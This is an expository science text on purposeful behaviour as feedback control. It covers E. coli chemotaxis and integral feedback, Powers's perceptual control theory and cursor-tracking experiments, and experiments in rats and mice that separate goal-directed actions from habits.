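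The length of a bacterium's memory affects how well it climbs a gradient. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, simulated cells that averaged the concentration over different periods. With an averaging time of about 0.3 s, cells moved some 250 µm up the gradient in 80 seconds. With 0.07 s they moved about 70 µm, because the average was too short to smooth out random fluctuations in binding. With 25 s they moved about 90 µm, because they missed real changes. The best averaging time was longer when the signal was noisier, and shorter when collisions with water molecules turned the cells off course faster.

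### Adaptation as integral feedback

The return of receptor activity to its earlier level is known as perfect adaptation. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that it works like the integral thermostat. If A is the receptors' activity, A₀ its resting level and m the amount of methylation, then in the simplest form

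dm/dt = k(A₀ − A).

The methylation level is the running total of the error, so it can stay constant only if A equals A₀. The attractant concentration does not appear in the equation.

No molecule in the cell performs this subtraction. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, had proposed how it could come about. In their mechanism, CheR is so short of time relative to its supply of receptors that it adds methyl groups at a constant rate, V_R. CheB acts only on active receptors, so it removes the groups at a rate that depends on A:

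dm/dt = V_R − V_B × A / (K + A),

where V_B is CheB's maximum rate and K is the activity at which it works at half that rate. The two rates balance when A = K × V_R / (V_B − V_R), and this is A₀. Close to that level, the equation reduces to the simple form above. With K = ½, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, a quarter of the receptors are active at rest. A cell with 50% more CheR would have a resting level of one half, and would return to that level just as exactly. If CheB also removed groups from inactive receptors, the concentration would enter the equation, and exact adaptation would need finely tuned amounts of both enzymes.

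A steady climb shows why this is useful for navigation. Within a wide range of concentrations, the receptors respond to relative changes, which means to the logarithm of the concentration. In suitable units, A = m − ln c near the resting level, so

dA/dt = k(A₀ − A) − d(ln c)/dt.

If ln c rises at a constant rate s, the activity settles at s/k below A₀. An integral thermostat would lag in the same way if the weather grew steadily colder. This leftover error is a fault in the thermostat, but in the bacterium it signals that conditions are improving and lengthens the run. If the concentration rises by 22% per millimetre, a cell swimming up the gradient at 20 µm/s meets an increase of 0.4% per second. With k = 0.1 per second, the error would approach 0.04, but only about a tenth of this would build up during a one-second run.

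### Testing how robust the adaptation is

Barkai and Leibler tested their proposal on a computer model with several methylation sites. They started with a version that adapted perfectly and randomly changed all its reaction rates and enzyme amounts, producing 6,157 altered versions. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, but the versions' adaptation times varied widely.

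Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then did the experiment in living cells. They engineered bacteria whose CheR level they could set with a chemical, added a saturating dose of attractant, and filmed the tumbling before and after. The textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* gives values read from their graphs. A precision of 1 means perfect adaptation.

| CheR level (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second at rest | Adaptation time | Precision |
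|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.19 | 22 min | 1.13 |
| 0.79 | 0.35 | 13 min | 1.16 |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 9 min | 0.82 |
| 2.23 | 0.50 | 5 min | 0.83 |
| 3.26 | 0.50 | 3 min | 0.99 |
| 5.74 | 0.65 | 1 min | 0.98 |

As CheR levels rose fifteenfold, the resting rate of tumbling more than tripled and the adaptation time fell by a factor of 22, but the precision of adaptation stayed within about 20% of perfect. Cells without CheR did not tumble. Adaptation took minutes rather than seconds in these experiments, and Andrews and colleagues suggest that such large doses may push the methylation enzymes to their maximum rate.

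The results fit the integral mechanism well, because it predicts which properties should vary and which should not. It also explains the older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in their tumbling rates and adaptation times, yet all adapt. Each cell has so few CheR molecules that their number varies by chance from cell to cell. Yi and colleagues make the stronger claim that any robust form of perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control. However, real adaptation is only nearly perfect, and it fails when attractant saturates the receptors.

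### The inner loop and the outer loop

Methylation forms a feedback loop inside the cell. The loop's set point, A₀, is a level of receptor activity and does not depend on where the cell is. A bacterium stuck to a glass slide adapts as well as a free one, although it cannot move towards food.

An outer loop that passes through the water makes the cell climb the attractant gradient. As the cell moves, the concentration around it changes, which alters receptor activity and so affects how long the cell keeps moving in that direction. No part of this loop compares the cell's position with a desired position. If the source of the attractant moved, the cells would begin to drift towards its new position without having to update a stored location.

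On a steady slope, the outer loop uses positive feedback, as Das and ten Wolde (2026) describe in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*. A chance movement up the gradient changes the internal signal in a way that prolongs it, while a movement down the gradient ends sooner. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had expected purposeful behaviour to depend on negative feedback from the goal, but here the negative feedback regulates the sensor. The outer loop starts to resemble their description only around a peak, because a cell that swims past the peak meets falling concentrations and soon tumbles.

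The two loops still depend on each other. Dufour and colleagues simulated cells with different resting levels of phosphate-carrying CheY, averaging the results of 10,000 identical cells at each level. Drift was fastest at about 2.4 µM, at the foot of the motor's response curve, below the steep part where the motor is most sensitive. At higher levels the cells tumbled more, and the difference between upward and downward runs shrank. A cell with the wrong set point can therefore adapt perfectly and still climb the gradient slowly. In steep gradients the outer loop can also disable the response. Fast climbing keeps the CheY signal low, and beyond a certain point simulated cells became trapped in a state where they no longer followed the gradient, unless their motors also adapted.

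### A hundredth of a bit per second

One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the cell is swimming up or down the gradient. To know the answer before each tumble, the cell would need about one bit per second. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the cells actually get.

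They stuck cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%, and used fluorescent labels to follow CheA's activity in 442 individual cells. They also recorded the random fluctuations in that activity when the concentration was constant. They combined these measurements with the paths of swimming cells to calculate how much information about changes in concentration reaches CheA. In a gradient that rises by 22% per millimetre, CheA receives about 0.009 bits per second. The cells nevertheless drift up the gradient at 0.86 µm/s, about 4% of their swimming speed.

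This is possible because a cell does not have to be right on any particular run. A slight bias adds up over hundreds of runs, as in the example with runs of 1.1 and 1.0 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues derived a limit on the drift that a given amount of information allows:

drift / swimming speed ≤ F × √(I × ln 2 / 12D).

I is the information in bits per second, D measures how fast random jostling turns the cell, and F depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles. F is about 0.53 for a typical cell in the experiments. Because of the square root, a cell with a quarter of the information can climb half as fast. At a hundredth of a bit per second, the limit is about 6% of swimming speed. Real cells use the little information they have efficiently, reaching roughly two thirds of the limit.

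In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that molecules arrive at a cell's surface at random, which limits how accurately any cell can measure a concentration. They argued that bacteria come close to this limit, and most of the field agreed for nearly 50 years. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) measured how close *E. coli* come to the limit, using aspartate at three background concentrations. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the relevant information in the arriving molecules. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mainly because the physical limit levels off there.

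Most of the information loss comes from noise inside the cell. Berg and Purcell had assumed that a cell must detect the direction of the gradient within a single run. Mattingly and colleagues show that this requirement is too strict, since their simulated cells climbed the gradient with a signal far below the threshold it implies. By the square-root rule, a cell that used 1% of the available information would climb at about a tenth of the speed of an otherwise identical cell that used all of it.

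### Whether the lost information matters

In the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) suggests that bacteria may not need the missing information. Earlier work found that their drift varies by only a few per cent over a wide range of noise levels. Noise in the motors may even help, because occasional very long runs carry cells to new patches of food.

Endres made a fuller argument in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (May 2026). The amoeba *Dictyostelium* chooses a direction by comparing the concentrations at its front and back, so noise sends it the wrong way. *E. coli* never chooses a direction, and noise only changes the length of its runs. If noise lengthens half of the 1.1-second upward runs to 1.3 s and shortens the other half to 0.9 s, the average is still 1.1 s and the drift is unchanged. This cancellation holds when the gradient is shallow, so that the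 response is proportional to the signal, and the noise is independent of the signal.

This explains how such noisy cells can navigate, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from less noise. The calculation compares noisy and quiet cells that respond equally strongly to the signal. A cell with a cleaner signal could respond more strongly, and would then climb faster. The results of Mattingly and colleagues concern this potential gain, so both sides can be right.

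Das and ten Wolde examine the strength of the response itself. They measure information flowing both ways round the outer loop: from changes in concentration to the cell's internal signal, and from that signal, through the cell's movement, back to the changes it meets next. For shallow gradients and weak responses they derive

relative drift = 4 × ρ/(1 + ρ) × √(information in) × √(information back),

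where ρ is the speed of sensory adaptation relative to the speed at which the cell's velocity changes. If either flow is zero there is no drift, however good the other is. Quadrupling one of them doubles the drift.

The formula matched simulations of *E. coli* without adjustment, as long as the response was weak. As the motors' response to the internal signal grew stronger, the drift rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came when the information flowing back was about 4 nats, or nearly 6 bits, over the cell's memory time. Beyond it, the motors reacted too much to noise. Too high a gain also harmed the thermostat, but there the cause was delay. Nobody has yet measured both flows in living cells to test the formula.

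### Food as a goal

Researchers agree on most of the mechanism, but it leaves open whether food is the cell's goal. One argument for calling food the goal is that the mechanism exists because it leads the cell to food. As Mattingly and colleagues note, cells that can follow gradients have an advantage over cells that only swim about, at least where nutrients are unevenly spread. On this view, climbing the gradient is a means to food, and steady receptor activity is a means to climbing. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* takes a similar view of adaptation in general, treating it as a way of maintaining biological functions and not as an objective in itself.

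The experiments suggest a narrower goal than food. The attractant in the 2021 measurements was methyl-aspartate, a modified form of aspartate that *E. coli* can sense but cannot use as food, and the cells still swam towards it. That was a success if their goal is a higher concentration of whatever binds to the receptors. It was a mistake if their goal is food, but nothing in the pathway from receptor to motor could detect it. Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and carrying one out applies here too, with natural selection in place of the torpedo's makers. The cell's behaviour is directed at higher concentrations, and food helps explain why cells have receptors for these particular chemicals. Whether the cell itself is therefore goal-directed depends on the definition.

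It is also less certain than the word "food" suggests what selection has shaped the cells to do. Climbing quickly, escaping from poor regions and staying near a peak are different tasks, and a cell that is good at one may be worse at another. According to Endres, Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola have argued that bacteria follow a cautious strategy that maximises their minimum uptake across all patterns of concentration. Researchers have also long selected laboratory strains for migrating in groups, which create much steeper gradients than those in most of these experiments. The finding that cells reach two thirds of the possible speed therefore shows how well they perform a task that the researchers chose, and a cell that climbs slowly in a shallow gradient may be doing well at a different one.

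## A person keeping a cursor on a target

An observer can read a thermostat's goal from its dial but has to find a person's goal another way. *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of papers by the American physicist and engineer William Powers, describes a method in which the observer disturbs something and sees whether the person puts it right. The method belongs to perceptual control theory, which Powers and two colleagues began publishing in 1960. According to the theory, organisms act to control what they perceive, just as the thermostat above the lamp controlled its reading rather than the room's temperature.

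Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a demonstration with a coin and two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each put a finger through one end, and one of them tries to keep the knot over the coin while the other pulls and relaxes. Their hands move in mirror image, as if the first person were copying the second. But if someone holds up a book to hide the second person's hand, the first still keeps the knot in place, because he or she needs to see only the knot and the coin.

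### The hidden disturbance

Powers did a computer version of this in experiments published in 1978. A person sat at a screen holding a handle that moved a short bar of light, the cursor, up and down. The computer added a disturbance that drifted at random, taking several seconds to rise and fall. Sixty times a second, it set

cursor position = handle position + disturbance.

The person had to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute, and could sense the disturbance only through the cursor. Practised people typically kept the distance between the cursor and the dots within about 2% of full scale.

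The mirror image follows from the equation, because the cursor stays at zero only if the handle is always at minus the disturbance. It is harder to see how anyone manages this, because the person's only information is the cursor's position, which hardly correlates with what the hand does.

Suppose an idealised person moves their hand at 6 cm per second for every centimetre the cursor is off target, always in the direction that reduces the error, while the disturbance swings smoothly 10 cm either way every 12 seconds. If we ignore reaction time, the cursor strays at most 0.87 cm from the target. The correlations (where 1 or −1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none) are close to those Powers measured.

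| Pair | Idealised person | Powers's subjects (size only) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and disturbance | −0.996 | above 0.99 |
| Cursor and disturbance | 0.09 | usually below 0.1 |
| Cursor and hand | 0 | usually below 0.1 |

The hand's position is a running total of past errors, like the accumulated heating in the integral thermostat. The cursor's position mainly reflects how fast the disturbance is changing. When the disturbance peaks, it briefly stops changing, so the cursor is almost on target when the hand is farthest from its starting point. Real runs fit this pattern less neatly. In one that Cziko reports, the hand's position had a correlation of −0.996 with the disturbance and 0.179 with the cursor.

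The results show that a near-zero correlation between what people see and what they do is no evidence that what they see has no effect on what they do. Powers went further and concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology" breaks down, because a researcher using a standard analysis would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant to the hand. That conclusion is too strong, because in the idealised case the cursor's position correlates perfectly with the hand's velocity, and a researcher who compared those two would find the connection.

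A strong correlation between hand movements and the disturbance can mislead too. If the computer halves the handle's effect on the cursor, the hand has to move twice as far to cancel the same disturbance. A researcher who plotted one against the other might conclude that the person had become twice as responsive, when only the handle's effect had changed. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. In one experiment he made the handle's effect stronger towards the edges of the screen. Most people didn't notice the change, but their hand movements followed the curve that it required.

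He also tried a handle that worked backwards near the centre of the screen, which made the feedback there positive. A few people complained that the handle was broken. They coped by jumping across the central region to places where the feedback was negative again.

### The test for the controlled variable

These experiments began with an instruction, so the experimenter already knew the goal. When Powers asked people to hold the cursor at a different height of their choice, they did so equally well, which shows that the set point was not in the apparatus. He then put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and asked people to pick one and hold it steady. The handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other.

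To find out which cursor a person has picked, an experimenter starts with a guess, say the second, and disturbs it by a known amount. Suppose that both the disturbance and the hand's effect on the cursor have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3 cm. If the hand were moving without regard to this disturbance, their variances, the squares of the standard deviations, would add up. The cursor would have a variance of 9 + 9 = 18, and so a standard deviation of about 4.2 cm. If the observed figure is only 0.6 cm, something is cancelling the disturbance. Powers's stability factor expresses this as

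S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance) = 1 − √(18 / 0.36) ≈ −6.1.

A factor near zero means the person is not controlling the cursor. If the third cursor has the same expected variance and an observed standard deviation of 4.2 cm, its factor is about −0.01, and the experimenter can rule it out. In Powers's experiments, controlled cursors typically had factors between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and 1 on short runs.

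The experimenter still has to check that the person is responsible for keeping the second cursor steady. If so, covering that cursor with a strip of card should make it wander, while covering the others should make no difference, and this is what Powers found. Disconnecting the handle should also make the second cursor wander. If it stayed steady, something other than the person would be holding it there.

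The controlled variable can be a relationship between objects rather than the position of any one object. With the same four cursors, people could keep two level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three in a straight line. Parker (2018), in *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Richard Marken asked six people to keep three cursors evenly spaced. The stability factors were about −11 for the distances between cursors, but only about −1 for the positions of the two cursors that people could move.

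The test can also separate goals that look almost identical. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a target beside it might be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line between them. Marken increased the horizontal distance between the two, so the same vertical error produced a smaller angle. People then tracked less accurately. So did a model that controlled the angle, but not one that controlled the vertical distance. This result favours the angle over the distance, but a variable nobody has considered might fit better still.

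### Reaching for a glass

According to Powers, a person's set points come from other control loops. When someone reaches for a glass of water, a high-level loop compares the seen position of the hand with that of the glass and detects that the hand is 30 cm short. It then gives the loops below a new set point, such as an elbow angle of 130 degrees instead of 90, rather than contracting any muscles itself. The elbow loop compares this with the angle it senses, and its output sets the target lengths of particular muscles for still lower loops.

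If someone jogs the reaching arm, the lowest loops can start to correct the movement before the loops above respond. If someone moves the glass, the loop that compares hand and glass changes the set points of the loops below it. Cziko adds that such a hierarchy can explain both why and how an action happens. The elbow opens because the loop above is bringing the hand to the glass, and the loops below determine how it opens. Powers proposed eleven levels for human beings, from the intensity of a sensation up through shapes, movements and relationships to more abstract things.

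Two people can test a small part of this. One holds an arm straight out and agrees to drop it as soon as the other pushes down on the hand. The arm resists the push for a fraction of a second, even though the person intends to move it in that direction. According to Powers, the lower loop holds the arm at its old position until the slower loop above changes the set point. The result fits his theory, but it also fits any account that combines a fast reflex with a slower decision, and it is evidence for two levels rather than eleven.

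In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) compared perceptions that the theory places at different levels. Sixteen students used the same response to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display. According to Parker, people took longer to respond when the perception was at a higher level. The movement was the same each time, so the muscles can't explain the difference. Still, many theories would predict that a sequence takes longer to recognise than a shape, because a sequence takes time to unfold.

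### How well the models fit

A simple model of tracking has one loop and two or three adjustable numbers, such as the gain and the set point. Parker reviewed 13 studies that compared human tracking with models of this kind and a few with more loops. Six of the studies reported correlations between the model's cursor movements and the person's. These ranged from 0.961 to 0.999, far higher than psychologists usually see.

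The high correlations between models and people are less impressive than they look, because any model that tracks well will resemble any person who does. In the idealised example, a model that produced the opposite of the disturbance would correlate at 0.996 with the hand, although no person could work that way, because the disturbance is invisible. Parker also found that the samples were small, that the author was the only participant in several studies, and that only four of the 13 studies tested a model on runs other than those used to fit it.

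In a 1989 experiment, Powers asked the participant to move the cursor about at will. He worked out the changing set point from the recorded movements and the model's own equations, then fed it into the model, which reproduced the movements with a correlation of 0.998. The behaviour is therefore consistent with a changing set point, but the close match was almost guaranteed because the set point came from the same movements.

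Parker and colleagues ran a stronger test by using models to predict runs they had not been fitted to. Twenty adults followed a randomly moving target. Models fitted to each person's first 15 runs reproduced that person's movements a week later with an average error of 1.82% of the target's range. The error was 1.91% for models fitted to the other participants. The difference was consistent enough to suggest that people have individual styles of control, but nearly all of the models' accuracy came from what good trackers have in common.

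### Whether tracking suits the theory too well

A tracking task gives people one clearly visible variable, a handle that affects it and an instruction to hold it steady. The disturbance is hidden, so no movement planned in advance could succeed. We would therefore expect people to behave like a control loop. Three of the studies in Parker's review compared control models with open-loop models. The control models generally did better, but two of the three studies specified the open-loop models poorly. Most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, so evidence against a purely open-loop model isn't evidence against them.

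Powers partly answered this by saying that the experiments were meant to demonstrate principles, not to begin a serious exploration of human nature. Supporters have since applied the theory to other species. Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in a paper also called *Living Control Systems*, trained 14 honey bees to feed from a drop of sugar solution and then switched on a fan 20 cm away. Thirteen of the bees landed on every trial, whether the wind came from the front, the left or the right. The bees tried several approaches and came to favour flying straight into the wind. This task is more natural than tracking, but it tests the theory much less strictly. The researchers assumed that the bees were controlling their distance to the food and did not test alternatives, and almost any theory in which bees want sugar would predict that they keep trying.

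The upper levels of the hierarchy have even less support. Cziko gives the example of a mother who flies across the United States to visit her sick son because staying at home would disturb her perception of herself as a good mother. That may well be true, but the test requires an experimenter to disturb the perception by a known amount and calculate what would happen if she did not control it, and nobody knows how to do that for a perception of this kind.

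Some neuroscientists find the general idea promising. Yin (2025), in *Aligning brain and behavior*, argues that recent experiments point to a hierarchy of feedback loops with set points inside the organism. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) credits Powers with making the control of perception the organising principle of behaviour, and it recommends hierarchical models of the nervous system. But it says that discovering such hierarchies directly from data and relating them to anatomy would be a major advance, one still to come.

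### Prediction and learning

Supporters of the theory are wary of explanations that rely on prediction. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, points out that a brain that calculated its muscle commands in advance would need to know the masses of the parts of the arm, the properties of the muscles and much else, and to do the calculations in real time, while a feedback loop needs none of this. This is a good argument against planning every movement in full, but a system can also use a rough prediction and correct the remaining error through feedback.

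People seem to anticipate the target's movement. They follow an unpredictable target with a lag of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 seconds, but can follow a regularly repeating one with no lag. A loop that responds only to the target's visible position cannot do this. If the target moves at 10 cm per second and the signal takes 0.2 seconds to have its effect, the loop is always responding to a position 2 cm behind the target's current one.

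Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, propose that people perceive a moving target as farther along than the signal from their eyes implies, by an amount that depends on its velocity. In the example, a shift of 10 × 0.2 = 2 cm would cancel the lag, and an ordinary feedback loop could then keep the cursor on the target. They offer this as a simpler explanation than a predictive model of the world. The shift still involves a very modest prediction that the target will keep moving at the same speed, much as the integral thermostat relied on the weather staying the same.

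This shift can't explain how people keep tracking a target with a regular motion when it disappears for a while. Parker notes that they continue the pattern, although their timing drifts and their movements become smaller. They must be using a memory of where the target would turn. Powers had suggested that a loop can run in imagination, with a remembered signal replacing the missing perception, but none of the tracking models in Parker's review included this.

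The biggest gap in the 13 studies is learning, which Powers called reorganisation. When errors in variables that matter to the organism's survival stay large, the control loops change by trial and error until those errors shrink, a little like *E. coli* tumbling into new directions until one leads to better conditions. None of the studies modelled this process. One came closest by following one person through six minutes of practice, during which the loop's gain rose. The rise shows that the person's policy changed, as any theory of motor learning would predict, but not how the person found a better one.

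## A rat pressing a lever for food

Psychologists have studied learning of this kind mostly in animals, often with a hungry rat in a box where pressing a lever delivers food. The rat soon presses steadily and appears to do so in order to eat. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought this explanation assumed too much understanding on the rat's part. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the alternative, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect: a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. On this account, the rat presses because it is in the box, and it does not need to know that pressing brings food.

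Steady pressing fits both descriptions, so psychologists now apply two criteria. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) calls an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in its causal link to its outcome and in the value of that outcome. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response brought rewards in the past, whatever the outcome is worth now.

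Suppose each press has a one-in-nine chance of producing a pellet, and a pellet is worth 9 units to the rat. A goal-directed rat has a small model of what pressing does and an evaluation of the result, so it would value a press at 1/9 × 9 = 1. If the pellet's value dropped to −9, the value of a press would drop to −1 at once, even if the rat had not touched the lever since. A habitual rat has only a policy, a tendency to press that past rewards have built up, and this stays the same until further presses have consequences.

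### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart. They gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one delivered regardless of what the rats did. According to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, the foods were sugar and grain pellets. The rats earned 50 pellets at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. The researchers then removed the lever, let the rats eat one of the foods, and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, repeating this until the rats refused that food. Finally, they put the lever back and counted presses without delivering any food.

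| | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Food earned by pressing | A | A |
| Food that came free | B | B |
| Food followed by illness | A | B |
| Expected pressing if goal-directed | Less | More |
| Expected pressing if habitual | Same as control | Same as experimental |

The experimental group pressed less, whether the two foods had come on separate days or had alternated within each session. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and both had lost their taste for one food.

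The result depends on testing the rats without food, which psychologists call an extinction test. If the lever had delivered pellets, a habitual rat would have pressed less after receiving food it now disliked, so it would have looked like a goal-directed rat. Without pellets, both groups got the same feedback from the lever, so the experimental rats could press less only by combining what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. Adams and Dickinson opened the feedback loop to find out what the rat already knew, whereas Powers left it closed when he tested for a controlled variable because he wanted to see the person cancel a disturbance.

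They also ran a second test with food, to check that the aversions to the two foods were equally strong. Nelson describes an earlier experiment, which Adams published in 1980. Rats with an aversion to their sucrose pellets pressed as much as the control rats in the extinction test, but less once the pellets came back. The second test showed that they had learned to dislike the pellets, even though this had not affected their pressing in the extinction test.

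### Changing what the lever does

To test the other criterion, researchers keep the food's value the same but weaken or reverse its connection with pressing, a manipulation psychologists call contingency degradation. In an omission schedule, for instance, food arrives without a press, and pressing delays it.

Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats to press two levers for food pellets. They then began delivering a sugar solution every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less than the other, while rats that had earned 360 on each lever pressed the two at similar rates.

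Unlike devaluation, this test requires the rat to discover the new rule through feedback. It therefore measures how readily experience changes the rat's pressing, and a rat that learns slowly could fail it even if its pressing is not habitual.

### Tasting the food again

The 1981 result left open how illness changes what a food is worth to a rat. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises experiments from the early 1990s in which Balleine and Dickinson considered two possibilities. The rat might learn that the food is a sign of coming illness, in which case one bout of illness should be enough to reduce its pressing. Or the illness might leave a hidden connection between the food and nausea, so that the rat discovers it dislikes the food only when it next tastes it.

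Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and were then made ill with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay that prevented an aversion. Some rats tasted the solution again before the extinction test. Only those that had been made ill immediately and had also tasted the solution again pressed less in the test. Rats that had been made ill immediately but had not tasted it again kept pressing for a drink they would have disliked.

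Changes in hunger and thirst have similar effects. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, report that Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a new food and then made them hungry. They pressed no faster unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry and then fed until full kept pressing until they had tried the food on a full stomach.

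Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. Four groups of seven rats drank a flavoured solution, either when thirsty or when not. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it when they were not thirsty.

| Drank the solution when | State in the extinction test | Presses per minute at end of training | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 6.2 | Pressed most |
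| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 4.2 | No increase |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 5.5 | No increase |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 5.5 | No increase |

The group that pressed most in the test had also pressed most in training, but this difference did not explain the result. When pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed faster than the others, so the solution was equally rewarding to them. The second group had lacked only the experience of drinking it when thirsty.

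Dickinson and Balleine named this process incentive learning. An animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular state by consuming it in that state. The learning is specific to the outcome. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes hungry rats that learned one action for pellets and another for liquid sucrose. When they became thirsty, they worked harder for the sucrose only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

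### Rescorla's contrary results

In 1992 and 1994 the psychologist Robert Rescorla published results that seemed to contradict this. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. In an extinction test, where both actions were available but neither produced food, the rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, although they had not tasted it since the illness.

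Balleine and colleagues suspected that the boxes caused the difference. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After the illness, the rats had pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing or pulling was the last thing a rat did before it reached the food.

To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pressed and then pulled, and the rest did the reverse. In the last session before the injection, rats that would become ill immediately made 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions per minute, while those that would become ill six hours later made 5.5 and 6.5. In the extinction test the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately did the second action less than the other rats, but the first action just as much. In another experiment,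 all 16 rats became ill immediately and half of them tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

This reconciles the two sets of results well, although each group had only eight rats. It is less clear why an action's position should matter. Balleine and colleagues suggest that surroundings associated with the sucrose directly excite the action nearest to it, and that illness removes this effect even if the rat doesn't taste the sucrose again. Another explanation they consider is that the last action is linked to the sucrose's most noticeable features, which illness spoils first.

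For actions further from the food, the rat's knowledge of what pressing leads to can be correct while its evaluation of the result is out of date. In the earlier example, the rat still multiplies 1/9 by 9 because it has not learned that the pellet is now worth −9. It updates that value through tasting, a separate feedback loop from the one through the lever. A full rat can therefore keep working for food it does not want, and may still be goal-directed. A thermostat does not have this problem, because turning the dial changes its target immediately.

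### How actions become habits

Adams suspected that his rats had been insensitive in 1980 because they had been trained too much. In experiments published in 1982, which Nelson recounts, he let rats earn either 100 or 500 pellets, one per press, then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in those that had earned 500.

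Repetition alone doesn't explain why rats become insensitive to the food's value. Other rats made about 500 presses but earned only 100 pellets. Those trained over two days remained sensitive to the food's value, but those trained over ten days did not. Rats that pressed relatively little also became insensitive if they ate several hundred free pellets while the lever was out of the box.

The schedule of rewards also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the two in 1983, matching some groups for the chance that a press would produce food and others for the rate at which food arrived. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not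 in the interval-trained ones.

Perez and Dickinson explain this by how closely pressing and food vary together. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of rewards, a ratio schedule gives

Y = nB,

where n is the chance that a press pays off. For an interval schedule, a common approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average interval in minutes and a is a constant that depends on the conditions. With n = 0.1, doubling the rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles the rewards from 1 to 2. With t = 0.5 and a = 1, it raises them only from 1.67 to 1.82. A rat on the interval schedule sees little sign that its efforts matter, and on this theory its knowledge of the link weakens.

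The theory can also explain some exceptions. Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats two levers, each delivering a different reward on an interval schedule, and the rats remained goal-directed. A rat that switches between levers keeps experiencing what happens when it stops pressing one of them.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, offers a different explanation, based on attention. In experiments in Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they were still goal-directed, although other methods had produced habits after about 360 rewarded presses. These rats had earned pellets during only half of the tones. When rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, they formed a habit, perhaps because they stopped attending to an action whose reward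 was certain. Bouton also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

### Two days or seven

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) had mice press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. They held each mouse's head still so that later studies can follow individual brain cells while a habit forms. They varied only the length of training. After the same initial training, one group had two daily sessions on a 30-second interval schedule and the other had seven.

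The researchers devalued the drink by letting the mice have as much as they wanted for 45 minutes. On one test day the mice drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another they drank the other flavour, to control for general fullness. Each time, the mice then had a ten-minute test without rewards. Mice with two days of interval training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while mice with seven days of training showed no reliable difference between the two test days.

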